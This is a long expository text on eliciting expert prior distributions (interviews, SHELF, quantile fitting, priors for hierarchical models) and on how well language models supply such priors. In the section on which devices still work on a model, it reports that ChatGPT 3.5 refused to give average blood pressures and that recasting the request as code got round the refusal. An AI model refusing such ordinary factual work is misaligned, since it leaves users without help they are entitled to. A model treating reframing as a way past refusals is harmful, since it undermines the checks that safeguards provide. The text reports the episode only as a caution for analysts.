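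In the verifying stage, the interviewer draws a curve through the answers and explains what it implies. In one example, the curve for the number of tanks a country will use gives a 27% chance of 400 to 600, a 17% chance of 600 to 1,000 and a 31% chance of 1,000 to 1,200. The subject may find the dip in the middle absurd and revise his answers, or he may have a reason for it, such as doubt about whether the tank will work in the tropics as well as the desert. The interviewer then offers pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right. Finally, the interviewer asks whether the subject would base his own bets on the curve.

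### Shortcuts that the manual advises against

Stael von Holstein and Matheson advise against sending subjects a questionnaire to fill in alone, because the results are usually seriously biased, even when the subject knows statistics well. A computer interview can adapt its questions to the subject's answers, but they find the resulting distributions "almost always centrally biased", meaning too narrow. They would use either method only with people who had experience of encoding, or where the decision did not justify the cost of an interviewer.

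They also advise against asking for the parameters of a named distribution, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. People will supply the numbers but "usually do not understand the full implications". Asking for just three quantiles is safer in that respect, but all three values can be plausible even if the whole distribution is too narrow.

The practitioners based these warnings on experience, not on a controlled comparison of the interview with its substitutes. Researchers who design clinical trials have similar concerns about questioning experts remotely. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for trials, found that over half the publications used some version of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator guides a group of experts. Some teams used post, email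 or online forms to save time, but these formats give fewer opportunities to help the experts or let them discuss their beliefs, and response rates are often low.

The usual way of asking a language model for a prior combines all these shortcuts. The prompt is a questionnaire administered by computer, with no interviewer, and it often asks for a mean and a standard deviation. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) notes that an earlier method, by Capstick and colleagues, assumes that a model can supply such parameters directly. The paper's own method avoids that assumption by building a prior from the raw scores that the model gives to possible next pieces of text. A language model may well be able to state the formula for a normal distribution better than most surgeons can, but the parameters it gives may still have implications that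 don't match what it has learned about infections.

### The four premises

The interview, and the use that analysts make of its results, rest on four premises:

1. The subject has a stable belief about the quantity.
2. The subject's answers depart from that belief in known directions.
3. The protocol reduces the departure.
4. Someone checks calibration separately, against known outcomes.

Stael von Holstein and Matheson explicitly assume that the subject has "an underlying knowledge" for the interviewer to draw out. But in their own procedure, the interview partly creates the belief it records. The engineer who lowered his estimate from 250 hours to 200 changed his mind rather than just reporting a belief more accurately. Kahneman and Tversky even consider it legitimate for the interviewer to try to shake a subject's conviction that extreme values won't occur. Changing a person's belief in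 this way does little harm, because the person leaves the interview with the new belief and can act on it. A language model that revises its answer in one conversation will normally start the next one without the revision, so the analyst has to decide which answer counts as the model's belief.

The premise that biases run in known directions has the best support. The Turkey experiment supports it, and Kahneman and Tversky report that about half of true values fall outside people's 80% intervals, when only a fifth should. The evidence that the protocol helps is weaker. Abbas and colleagues found a small advantage for one form of question over another, but they did not test the whole interview.

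The calibration premise is needed because the interview is designed only to produce a faithful report of what the expert believes. The overconfident surgeon, whose 90% intervals contained the true rate 59% of the time, could define the quantity exactly, explain extreme outcomes, choose consistently between bets and agree to stake her own money on the final curve. The conditioning stage might well have widened her distributions, but if it did not, the verifying stage would not reveal her overconfidence, because the interviewer compares her answers only with one another and with what she says she believes.

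The manual treats calibration as a separate topic that depends on the subject's record with past events. But that record can't show why the probabilities are off. In the manual's example, events rated at 20% happened 35% of the time. The subject may have misjudged them or had a reason to understate their probabilities. According to the manual, honesty is impossible to isolate, and paying subjects by a scoring rule would probably do little because the rewards they face at work are usually much stronger.

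An analyst could use the record to correct the subject's future answers. The authors almost always train the subject instead, because he would object to someone else changing his judgment. They give him practice questions with feedback, and they think it doesn't matter whether these are about his field or are almanac questions, such as how much whiskey was legally produced in the United States in 1970. They offer no evidence for this assumption, which is a bold one if calibration varies by topic. The subject's objection doesn't apply to a language model, so an analyst can adjust its numbers, provided that the correction comes from questions similar to the one at hand.

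### Which devices still work on a model

The workshop on AI risk modelling described by Jackson and colleagues recommended putting simulated experts through a structured process like those used for people. One example was the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback from the others. But the designers of these processes had human weaknesses in mind, and some of their techniques make little sense for a model.

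Building rapport matters less with a model, which has no career to protect and whose cooperation an interviewer doesn't need to win. Still, training can give a model habits that resemble a motive to distort its answers. In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues print an exchange in which ChatGPT 3.5 refused to give average blood pressures for a set of medical conditions, even when asked to imagine being an expert. When the user asked instead for computer code specifying a prior for a random person's systolic blood pressure, it gave a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10. The questions were not identical, but the change of format seems to have avoided the refusal. An analyst who uses a model should check whether its answers depend on how a question is asked, rather than look for career concerns.

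The probability wheel also loses most of its value. It lets people see a probability without having to name one, but a text prompt has to give the size of the orange sector as a number. Asking a model to choose between bets may still be useful, because its choices can be compared with its stated probabilities. A hypothetical prize is harder to justify. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that replaces the prize with a notice that the squared error of the answer will determine the model's score. A person can gain or lose from such a rule. A model that receives no score has nothing to gain or lose, though the notice can still change its answer.

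Anchoring is much easier to control with a language model than with a person. A surgeon remembers her previous answers, but an analyst can ask the model each question in a separate conversation. The median then can't pull the quartiles towards it, and the analyst doesn't need to hide the plotted points. Anchoring is also easier to measure, because an analyst can test two anchors on the same model, whereas Kahneman and Tversky needed two groups of people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which describes a Delphi panel made up only of language models, points out that every input is explicit, so an analyst can repeat an elicitation and change one thing at a time.

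Using separate conversations removes the model's earlier estimates from its context, but also removes any useful considerations that came up earlier. One solution is to collect the background facts and extreme scenarios first, then include the same text in every conversation without any earlier estimates.

The prompt can still contain an anchor. The prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* show the model the required format with an example answer of 0.50 for "No" and 0.50 for "Yes". Stael von Holstein and Matheson identify fifty-fifty as the natural anchor for any event with two outcomes. The example may not affect a given model, but the analyst can test this by changing it to 0.20 and 0.80 and asking again.

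The clairvoyance test matters at least as much for a model as for a person, because a model that has to reply with only a number can't ask what a vague question means, as a surgeon could. It will pick an interpretation without saying which. The mismatch Zou and Liu found over regression coefficients is an example.

Extreme scenarios are also still worth trying, with some care. A language model can readily write a story in which the infection rate reaches 20%. But people tend to judge an outcome's probability by the coherence of the story leading to it, and a model might likewise give too much weight to its own fluent stories. The manual recommends balancing such a story with an equally convincing one that leads to the opposite outcome. An analyst can ask for the distribution with and without the scenarios to see whether they widen it or only shift it.

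### Prompts based on expert protocols

In *Had enough of experts?*, a longer version of the same work, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) tried prompts that imitate expert elicitation. They had a model describe a suitable expert, then told it to play that role, follow an elicitation protocol and finish with a named distribution. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, so repeated questions mostly got the same answers.

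Selby and colleagues based their first experiment on a study by Stefan and colleagues, who had interviewed six psychologists about typical small-to-medium effects in their specialities. They put similar questions to several models, asking each to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, in prompts that either did or did not mention SHELF. One question concerned the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Most models centred their priors between 0.2 and 0.25, but GPT-4 centred its around 0.5. Mistral 7B gave a distribution with the same tail shape whatever the prompt. Some other models gave heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability, when asked to play an expert, simulate a conference or use SHELF. Naming a particular branch of psychology had no noticeable effect.

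The experiment had no true values, so it can't show whether the heavier tails were an improvement, although an interviewer would hope for them from an overconfident person. Mentioning SHELF is also different from carrying it out. In a sample reply, ChatGPT 3.5 used SHELF to produce a prior for December temperatures in the German city of Kaiserslautern. It first set an anchor by stating a typical range of −2°C to 7°C, then played both the interviewer and an invented expert.

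The experiment's other question was about correlations, and the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with one peak. The other models gave a "bathtub" shape, with high probability near 0 and 1 and low probability in between, which is a strange belief about typical small-to-medium effects. The models had stated their priors as beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1 and take a bathtub shape when both parameters are below 1. This looks like the mistake that the manual warns about, where the parameters seem reasonable until someone plots the distribution. The prompts left out the verifying stage, which would have caught it.

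Selby and colleagues also examined how confident the models were on 25 invented tasks in fields such as healthcare, economics and education. Each answer was a beta distribution, whose two parameters add up to roughly the number of observations the prior is worth. The GPT models were consistently more confident than the Llama models, and Mistral 7B occasionally gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more, which makes the prior worth over a thousand observations. Confidence depended more on the model than on the task. If the priors reflected real knowledge, one would expect them to be narrower on familiar subjects than on obscure ones, but confidence did not clearly differ between fields.

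Only the weather experiment compared the priors with real data. The models gave priors for daily temperature and rainfall in December for 25 cities, and Selby and colleagues counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict the weather better than the prior did. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for calculating a standard deviation, so the prior was essentially useless. The priors were somewhat better for large cities. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well give better weather priors. The comparison also used squared error, which depends only on the centre of each prior, so a model could have scored well with intervals that were far too narrow.

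## Fitting a distribution to stated quantiles

An expert who answers a few questions about an uncertain quantity supplies a few points of her distribution, and the analyst has to fill in the rest. He usually does this by quantile fitting. He picks a family of curves and chooses the member whose quantiles come closest to hers. She never has to name a mean or a standard deviation, so the method avoids one of the shortcuts Stael von Holstein and Matheson warned against. But the analyst's choice of family determines much of the final prior.

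### The calculation

Suppose the expert states several pairs (p_i, q_i), where q_i is her p_i-quantile. The analyst picks a family with parameters θ and cumulative distribution function F. He can then make the fitted probabilities as close as possible to the stated ones:

minimise Σ (F(q_i; θ) − p_i)²

Or he can do the same for the values:

minimise Σ (F⁻¹(p_i; θ) − q_i)²

An analyst can fit a normal distribution to the stated values by linear regression. The distribution's p-quantile is μ + σz_p, where μ and σ are the parameters to be fitted and z_p is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution, so the analyst regresses the stated values on the z_p. For a lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, the analyst regresses the logarithms of the stated values instead.

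Suppose a surgeon is unsure how long patients who develop an infection after bowel surgery stay in hospital on average. She gives 8, 12 and 20 days as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The z_p are −1.645, 0 and 1.645, and the regression reduces to:

μ = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3

σ = (q₃ − q₁) / 3.29

The normal distribution therefore has a mean of 13.3 days and a standard deviation of 3.65. The logarithms of her answers are 2.08, 2.48 and 3.00, which give a lognormal with μ = 2.52 and σ = 0.28. The table compares these two curves with her answers and also shows the normal and lognormal curves that best match her probabilities.

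| | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the surgeon said | 8 | 12 | 20 | nothing |
| Lognormal, fitted to the log values | 7.9 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Normal, fitted to the values | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 21.8 |
| Lognormal, fitted to the probabilities | 7.7 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Normal, fitted to the probabilities | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 17.7 |

The only thing the surgeon said about stays above 20 days is that they have a 5% chance. The values in the last column come from the distribution family and the fitting rule, and they differ by six days.

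A curve with two parameters usually can't match three quantiles exactly, so it leaves residuals, the gaps between stated and fitted values. These contain one piece of information, which is where the median sits between the outer quantiles. The surgeon's median of 12 is two days below the midpoint of 8 and 20. The normal distribution is symmetric, so it misses her three answers by 0.7, 1.3 and 0.7 days. The lognormal fits more closely because it has a longer upper tail. The normal's 1.3-day miss at the median is worse than it looks, because the fitted curve gives a 36% chance of a stay below 12 days, and she had said 50%.

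Fitting the probabilities gets the median right but can make a tail badly wrong. The last curve in the table puts the chance of a stay above 20 days at about 1 in 1,700, when the surgeon had said 1 in 20. The fitting rule barely penalises this error because the fitted probability of a stay of 20 days or less can't exceed 1, so it can be at most 0.05 above her 0.95.

Adding a third parameter that shifts the curve removes the residuals but doesn't make the tail more trustworthy. Subtracting 4 from each of the surgeon's answers gives 4, 8 and 16, which a lognormal fits exactly. When this curve is shifted back up by 4 days, it puts the 99% point at 25.3 days and makes an average stay below 4 days impossible, although the surgeon said neither.

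### Quartiles, chips and feedback

SHELF, the Sheffield framework, includes several ways to collect the points. In the quartile method, each expert first writes the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence. She then gives her median and quartiles, using the same halving as the interval technique. The method uses quartiles because people tend to judge extreme quantiles poorly.

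In the roulette method, which Selby and colleagues also describe, the expert places chips in bins to build a histogram. The surgeon might have 20 chips, worth 5% each, and ten bins that cover 6 to 26 days in steps of two. If she places 1, 4, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 chips in the first eight bins, she has put 5% of the probability below 8 days, 50% below 12 and 95% below 20, as before. She has also put 25% below 10 days, which her three quantiles did not specify. But she can't express a 1% chance with chips worth 5%, and people may arrange chips into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about each bin. For that reason, SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles instead, or tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts.

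Oakley (2024), in *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework*, documents the software that fits the curves. The software tries up to ten families of distributions, fits each by minimising squared error in the probabilities, and reports which fits best. He warns that with only three judgments the best fit is likely to be the skew-normal, an asymmetric version of the normal distribution, because it has three parameters. *bayprior* (2026), a newer package, also offers moment matching, in which the analyst chooses the distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation.

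*Getting Started with SHELF*, a tutorial, shows that distributions can fit the same quartiles closely and still differ widely in the tails. In its example, two experts agree on 25%, 30% and 40% as the quartiles for a candidate's share of the vote. Distributions from ten smooth families match the stated probabilities to within 0.06, but their 5% quantiles range from 2.1% to 20% of the vote, and their 95% quantiles from 48.6% to 64.1%. A histogram matches the quartiles exactly and puts those two quantiles at 5% and 88%. The tutorial suggests that the analyst might use a beta distribution because it can be restricted to values between 0% and 100%, even though another family fits slightly better.

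Since the stated quantiles can't settle the choice, the analyst asks the expert about other features of the fitted curves. Oakley's software can report any quantile or probability of a fitted curve, including ones the expert never gave. The analyst might tell the surgeon that the lognormal gives a 1 in 100 chance of an average stay above 23.8 days. If she thinks that chance is far too low, she can revise her answers or the analyst can try another family. This feedback makes the curve a better description of what she believes.

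Quantiles are not the only possible raw material. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, has the expert supply example values x_i, each with a number z_i for how plausible it is. The analyst then fits the height of the curve, its density f, to those numbers:

minimise Σ (f(x_i; θ) − z_i)²

Experts find it hard to state a density, so Pitcan calculated how large their errors could be before the analyst would do better using the examples alone. For the two families analyzed, the stated densities help as long as their typical error is below roughly 60% of the true density. In simulations with 30 examples, the limit was 58% for one family and 65% for the other. The calculation assumes that errors average to zero around the expert's own belief, so it concerns how faithfully experts report their beliefs, not whether those beliefs are calibrated.

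### Why three quantiles cannot expose overconfidence

Suppose a second surgeon knows exactly as much as the first but is overconfident, and gives 10, 12 and 16 days. Her outer quantiles are half as far from the median as the first surgeon's. A normal distribution fitted to her values has a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and it misses them by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 days, half as much as for the first surgeon. Her overconfident answers therefore seem to fit better. If the analyst compares probabilities instead, the two surgeons' residuals are identical, because halving every distance from the median doesn't change the shape of the distribution.

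More quantiles would show the shape in more detail but wouldn't reveal overconfidence, because an overconfident expert can state nine quantiles that fit a normal distribution exactly. Feedback wouldn't reveal it either, because the second surgeon would agree with a 99% point of about 17 days. Only a comparison with true values would show that she is overconfident.

### OpenEstimate

Renda and colleagues made that comparison for language models in OpenEstimate, and they also varied how they asked for the priors. They took 43 statistics from the jobs site Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook, a database of private companies and their funding, and 74 from NHANES, a large US health survey. Of these 178 statistics, 19 are plain averages and the rest describe subgroups defined by up to three conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol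 above a certain level. Anyone with the data can calculate such a figure, but it is unlikely to have been published, so a model has to estimate it rather than recall it.

They kept a subgroup only if its conditions changed the average by at least 5%. This makes the questions harder, but it also affects measured calibration. If a respondent centres her priors near the overall average, the rule removes many of the cases where she would have been nearly right. She could be calibrated over randomly chosen subgroups and still look overconfident on the ones they kept. The effect should be small where her priors are much wider than 5%.

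The six models, all now old, were GPT-4, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. Renda and colleagues compared each prior with an estimate from a small random sample of real cases, such as five patients or five job advertisements. The table shows how often o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than the sample estimate. The last two columns show how often combining the prior with a sample beat using the sample alone.

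| Topic | Prior beats 5 cases | Prior beats 10 cases | Prior beats 30 cases | Prior plus 5 cases beats 5 cases | Prior plus 30 cases beats 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages (Glassdoor) | 39% | 26% | 9% | 72% | 46% |
| Finance (PitchBook) | 60% | 50% | 38% | 72% | 57% |
| Health (NHANES) | 70% | 55% | 36% | 77% | 51% |

Renda and colleagues say the priors are worth about five observations, though the figure varies by topic. The sample size at which o4-mini and the sample win equally often is below five for wages, about ten for finance and between ten and twenty for health. But measured by average error, most models did no better than a sample of five and some did much worse, which suggests that a minority of very bad estimates offset the many good ones.

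A prior as informative as five observations still helps someone who has only five observations of their own. With 30 observations, the prior made little difference on health and finance and slightly hurt on wages. These results describe accuracy; to be calibrated as well, the prior would have to be about as wide as the uncertainty that remains after five observations. On finance, the models' priors were narrower than that and also less accurate.

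The models were overconfident on two of the three topics, finance and health. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For finance, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values, so their standard deviations were less than half as large as they should have been. The models were less overconfident on health. On wages they were underconfident, so widening every prior by the same factor would have made the wage priors worse.

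Renda and colleagues also counted how many true values fell into each quarter of the stated distributions. Every model had more than 25% in the lowest quarter, so they all tended to overestimate. On finance, the highest quarter also held more than 25%, as one would expect from priors that are too narrow. Their summary score adds up the four absolute gaps from 25%, and zero is meant to be perfect. Chance alone inflates the score, though, and a perfectly calibrated respondent would average about 0.21 on the 43 wage questions. So it isn't surprising that most differences between models were not statistically significant.

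o3-mini and o4-mini did best overall on the CRPS. All the models scored about the same as a five-case sample on finance, but the smaller ones did badly on health. The models' uncertainty was only sometimes informative. Wider priors tended to go with larger errors on health, but not reliably on finance or wages.

### Three ways of asking

Renda and colleagues tested whether the form of the question matters by eliciting priors from o4-mini and GPT-4o in three ways. The models either named a distribution and gave its parameters, gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, or gave a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers compared accuracy, calibration, CRPS and the width of the priors, and concluded that no setting they tried had a "consequential impact". Changing the system prompt, the temperature or the amount of reasoning didn't help much either. They describe the protocols slightly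 more favorably in the abstract, where they report that performance improves modestly depending on how one elicits uncertainty.

This is the most direct evidence on whether quantile questions make a language model's priors better calibrated, and it suggests they help very little. However, the three prompts were more alike than their names imply, and the quantile and direct prompts each included part of the other. With the quantile prompt, the model had to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution before giving any quantiles. With the direct prompt, it had to explain what its parameters meant in terms of medians, quantiles and credible intervals.

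The prompting also stopped at the first full answer. An analyst using SHELF would have shown the expert the fitted curve and asked whether she accepted what it implied. Renda and colleagues tested different question formats, which are only one part of the human method.

### Newer models

Newer models are also overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on two of the same sources, Glassdoor and NHANES. Across all models and settings, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models within a family had better coverage, at 42.6% for Claude Opus and 9.5% for Claude Haiku. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly improve coverage.

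Part of that gap may come from the wording. The study's sample question asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase normally refers to sampling error, which is small in a large survey. A model that took it literally would give a narrow interval even if its uncertainty about the percentage was large. Renda and colleagues instead told their models to express uncertainty about the population's true value.

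The errors also changed direction. The older models in OpenEstimate tended to guess too high, while the newer models guessed too low on the health survey's percentages, with a median estimate of 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Both the models and the questions differed, so it's unclear which caused the reversal. Either way, an analyst can't assume, as the second premise of the human methods would require, that a bias measured on one set of questions will have the same sign on another.

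Zou and Liu also found inconsistent widths. They elicited standard deviations for regression coefficients from their models, and the coverage of intervals based on these ranged from 10% to 100%. Neither study compared quantile questions with other formats, so the finding that the protocol hardly matters still needs to be tested on current models.

### Why the format might matter less to a model

People don't have a finished distribution in mind, and the format of the question affects how they construct one. Someone who has just stated a median may place the quartiles too close to it. A language model might instead start with a named distribution, such as a normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 5, and calculate whatever it is asked for from that. It would then give 80 and 5 if asked for parameters, and 71.8 and 88.2 if asked for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Both answers would describe the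 same prior, so changing the format could not make it wider.

OpenEstimate's results don't establish this hypothesis. The three prompts may have been too similar to produce different answers, or the effects may have been too small to detect with 178 questions and two models.

Other research shows that format can affect models' confidence, at least for a different kind of question. For short factual answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared the confidence a model states in words with the probability it gives to the words of its answer. Changing the text around a fixed answer shifted the gap between the two by about as much as the gap itself. Most of the models were small. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models spread their probability over several candidate answers instead of rating one. This improved calibration on several sets of questions but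 worsened it on a set of hard mathematics problems. In these studies, the models judged whether an answer was right and had no obvious named distribution to default to, so the hypothesis could still hold for numerical quantities.

The spacing of a model's stated quantiles can help test whether it calculated them from a normal distribution. In any normal distribution, the 95% quantile is 2.44 times as far from the median as the 75% quantile is, so calculated answers should show that ratio, apart from rounding. The normal example in OpenEstimate's quantile prompt has evenly spaced values of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30, which give a ratio of 2. A model that copied the example's pattern would give a ratio near 2. This test requires only the models' original replies, not a new experiment.

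A stronger test would remove the instruction to choose a family. The analyst could ask for each quantile in a separate conversation, without mentioning any distribution, and check whether the answers still lie on a standard curve. He could also name different families in otherwise identical prompts. If the outer quantiles changed with the named family but the median did not, at least part of the model's uncertainty would be coming from the family. Quantities whose distributions should have two peaks would be especially informative. For example, a hospital's average stay might be about 7 days if it has adopted a fast recovery programme and about 14 if it hasn't. A model that always started from a normal distribution would put its highest probability near 10 days, where hardly any hospital's average would fall, even if it could correctly describe both groups.

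*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains small predictors to read seven quantiles of a model's numerical answers from its internal activity, before it writes anything. These quantiles describe the answers the model would give if asked many times, which may differ from the prior it states. But if they suggested two peaks or a long tail while the stated quantiles fit a normal curve, that would be evidence that the model adopts the named distribution late in its computation and discards something it had represented.

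## Eliciting priors for hierarchical models

A surgeon has seen hospitals with high and low infection rates but has never observed τ, the standard deviation between hospitals. The right value of τ also depends on what else the analyst's model includes. Suppose τ is 4.2 percentage points in a model with no hospital-level predictors. If the analyst adds each hospital's share of emergency operations, and that share explains half of the variance between hospitals, τ falls to 3.0, even though the hospitals haven't changed.

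Mikkola and colleagues distinguish parameters that have meaning only within a model from quantities such as the weight of a star, which has a meaning outside the model astronomers use to estimate it. Statisticians still disagree about whether elicitation should depend on the model. An analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by asking the expert about observable quantities, such as numbers of infections, and inferring the parameters from the answers.

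### Asking about data

Kadane, Dickey and colleagues published an early method of this kind, for linear regression, in 1980. *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) describes how it works. The expert predicts the outcome at chosen values of the explanatory variables, giving her median and then her 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% quantiles. The analyst then asks her to imagine certain results and revise her predictions. A larger revision means she held her first opinion less firmly.

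The method requires people to judge the tails of a distribution and to revise their opinions far enough when they hear new data, and people do both badly. Kadane and colleagues found that the answers often implied extreme values for how much the expert knew about the random error. Garthwaite and Dickey therefore asked the expert to imagine two experiments under identical conditions and give her median for the difference between their results. The computer then told her that the difference was half as large as she had said, and she gave a new median for the next pair. *Eliciting a Prior Distribution for the Error Variance in Normal Linear Models*, by Elfadaly and Garthwaite, extended this to five imaginary data sets, containing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 differences, so that one odd answer matters less.

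Elfadaly and Garthwaite designed the question for random error, but it also works for τ if two hospitals replace the two experiments. Suppose the surgeon's median gap is 4 percentage points, and the analyst tells her that the first pair of hospitals differs by 2. If she lowers her median for the next pair to 3.8, their formula implies that her prior carries as much weight as about nine observed gaps. If she lowers it to 3.4, it carries as much weight as about three. A difference of 0.4 points in one answer cuts the weight of the prior by two thirds, which is a good reason to ask more than once.

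### From predictions to priors, step by step

Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, describe a method that works for almost any model:

1. The analyst chooses a model for the data and a family of priors. The family has adjustable settings λ, called hyperparameters, such as the centre and width of the prior for τ.
2. He divides the possible data into categories, for example 0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15 or more infections in 100 operations, and the expert gives a probability for each.
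3. He works out what probability the model and priors give to each category for any λ, and treats the expert's answers as noisy versions of those probabilities.
4. A computer searches for the λ under which her answers are most likely.
5. The analyst checks how closely the resulting priors reproduce her answers.

In symbols, with θ for the model's parameters, the probability of category i is:

P_i(λ) = ∫ P(Y in category i | θ) × p(θ | λ) dθ

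The expert's stated probabilities p_1 to p_n then follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of probabilities that add up to 1:

(p_1, …, p_n) ~ Dirichlet(αP_1(λ), …, αP_n(λ))

The expert's stated probabilities scatter around the P_i(λ), and a larger α means less scatter. The estimate of α is roughly (n − 1) / (2 × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the P_i(λ) and the expert's probabilities. A hierarchical model needs one more layer of averaging, because the computer averages over the hospital's rate for a given μ and τ before averaging over μ and τ.

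Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. After reading a short text with some typical heights, each student gave five quantiles for male height at birth and at ages 2.5, 10 and 17.5. For comparison, the students also gave priors for the model's parameters directly. One parameter is average adult height, which an earlier study of real data had estimated at 174.6 cm. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each student's prior for this parameter.

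| Student | Prior from predicted heights (cm) | Prior from direct questions (cm) | α, predicted heights | α, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174.5 ± 0.9 | 176.2 ± 10.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 191.7 ± 2.1 | 172.7 ± 10.1 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 177.1 ± 1.9 | 174.6 ± 12.1 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 174.5 ± less than 0.1 | 50.5 ± 8.0 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 174.4 ± 1.0 | 159.7 ± 12.5 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

Every student felt more comfortable predicting heights than answering direct questions, and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs. The values of α were also better for the prediction method, though some of this advantage is built in because the method chooses priors to reproduce the predictions. Direct questions also produced one absurd prior, with an average adult height of 50.5 cm.

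But the second student's predictions gave a prior centred on 191.7 cm, more than eight standard deviations above the real figure, while their direct answer was close to that figure and suitably vague. That student had the second-highest α of the five. Both α and the students' comfort are evidence of faithful reporting, but a prior can do well on both and still be badly overconfident.

### A prior for τ from gaps between hospitals

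If the surgeon puts the typical gap between two hospitals at 4 points, then τ is 4 / 0.954, or 4.2, because the median gap is 0.954τ. She isn't sure of the typical gap, so the analyst asks for her quantiles and she gives 2, 4 and 8 points as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Dividing each by 0.954 gives 2.1, 4.2 and 8.4 for τ. Each number is double the one before, so a lognormal distribution fits all three exactly:

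log τ ~ N(1.43, 0.42²)

The question must make clear that it asks about the typical gap, meaning the median across all possible pairs of hospitals, because the surgeon might easily think of a single pair instead. Even if τ were exactly 4.2, the gap for one random pair would have a 5% quantile of 0.4 points and a 95% quantile of 11.6, because some pairs are alike and others far apart. Uncertainty about τ can only spread these quantiles further apart relative to the single-pair median. No prior for τ can therefore produce quantiles of 2, 4 and 8 for a single pair, and an analyst who gets those answers to the single-pair question should ask again.

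### What the prior predicts

To see what this prior implies for a new hospital, the analyst can hold μ at 8% and simulate infection rates. One run might draw a τ of 6.4 percentage points and a hospital 1.5 standard deviations below average, which gives an infection rate of −1.6%.

About 5% of the simulated hospitals have a negative infection rate, and the middle 90% run from roughly 0% to 16%. The problem comes from combining large values of τ with a normal distribution in percentage points. The surgeon's answers and the lognormal were both reasonable.

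The usual remedy is to model the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The surgeon doesn't need to know about the change, because the analyst can treat her gaps of 2, 4 and 8 points as pairs of hospitals centered on 8%, with rates of 7% and 9%, 6% and 10%, and 4% and 12%. In log-odds, those pairs imply a τ of 0.29, 0.58 and 1.24. A lognormal prior with a median of 0.59 fits these values closely, and the middle 90% of new hospitals now have rates from 2.7% to 21%. She may still find 21% too high, but it is a possible rate that she can discuss.

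On the log-odds scale, a prior can have absurd consequences that are hard to see from its parameters. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of language models, gives every standard deviation in its multilevel model the same "weakly informative" prior, a half-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. That may be sensible for its own standardised data, but suppose we used the same prior for τ, the standard deviation between hospitals. The prior's median is 1.9, and if τ were 1.9, 95% of hospitals would have infection rates between 0.2% and 79%. Averaged over the whole prior, about one new hospital in seven would have an infection rate above 50%.

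### Dependence, and priors that predict the same data

The surgeon has so far given a prior for τ with μ held fixed. If she is also unsure of μ, the analyst needs to know how she thinks the two are related. An operation with a higher average infection rate probably also has larger gaps between hospitals, in percentage points. Independent priors for μ and τ leave out this relationship and will sometimes combine a μ of 4% with a τ of 8.4 points, which implies negative rates for nearly a third of hospitals. Modelling the rates in log-odds rules out impossible rates, but μ and τ may still be dependent.

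Asking experts directly about dependence between parameters soon becomes impractical. A standard approach discussed by Mikkola and colleagues requires a covariance matrix, which has 55 distinct numbers for ten parameters. Hartmann and colleagues' method can recover a joint prior from predictions of a single outcome under varied conditions. In their simulations, about 15 sets of conditions were enough for priors with up to five or six parameters. However, the experts were simulated too, and their answers contained exactly the kind of noise the method assumes.

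Different priors can also predict the same data, in which case step 4 has more than one solution. For example, one of the two experts described earlier has a standard deviation of 2 points for μ and a τ of 0.5, while the other has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a τ of 2. Both expect a rate of 8% at a new hospital, but an elicitor can tell them apart by asking about gaps between hospitals or by giving them imaginary data. Suppose they are told that another hospital's true rate is 12%. The first expert raises her estimate for the new hospital to 11.8%, because she takes the news to be mostly about the average. The second raises hers only to 8.2%, because she thinks the other hospital is unusual.

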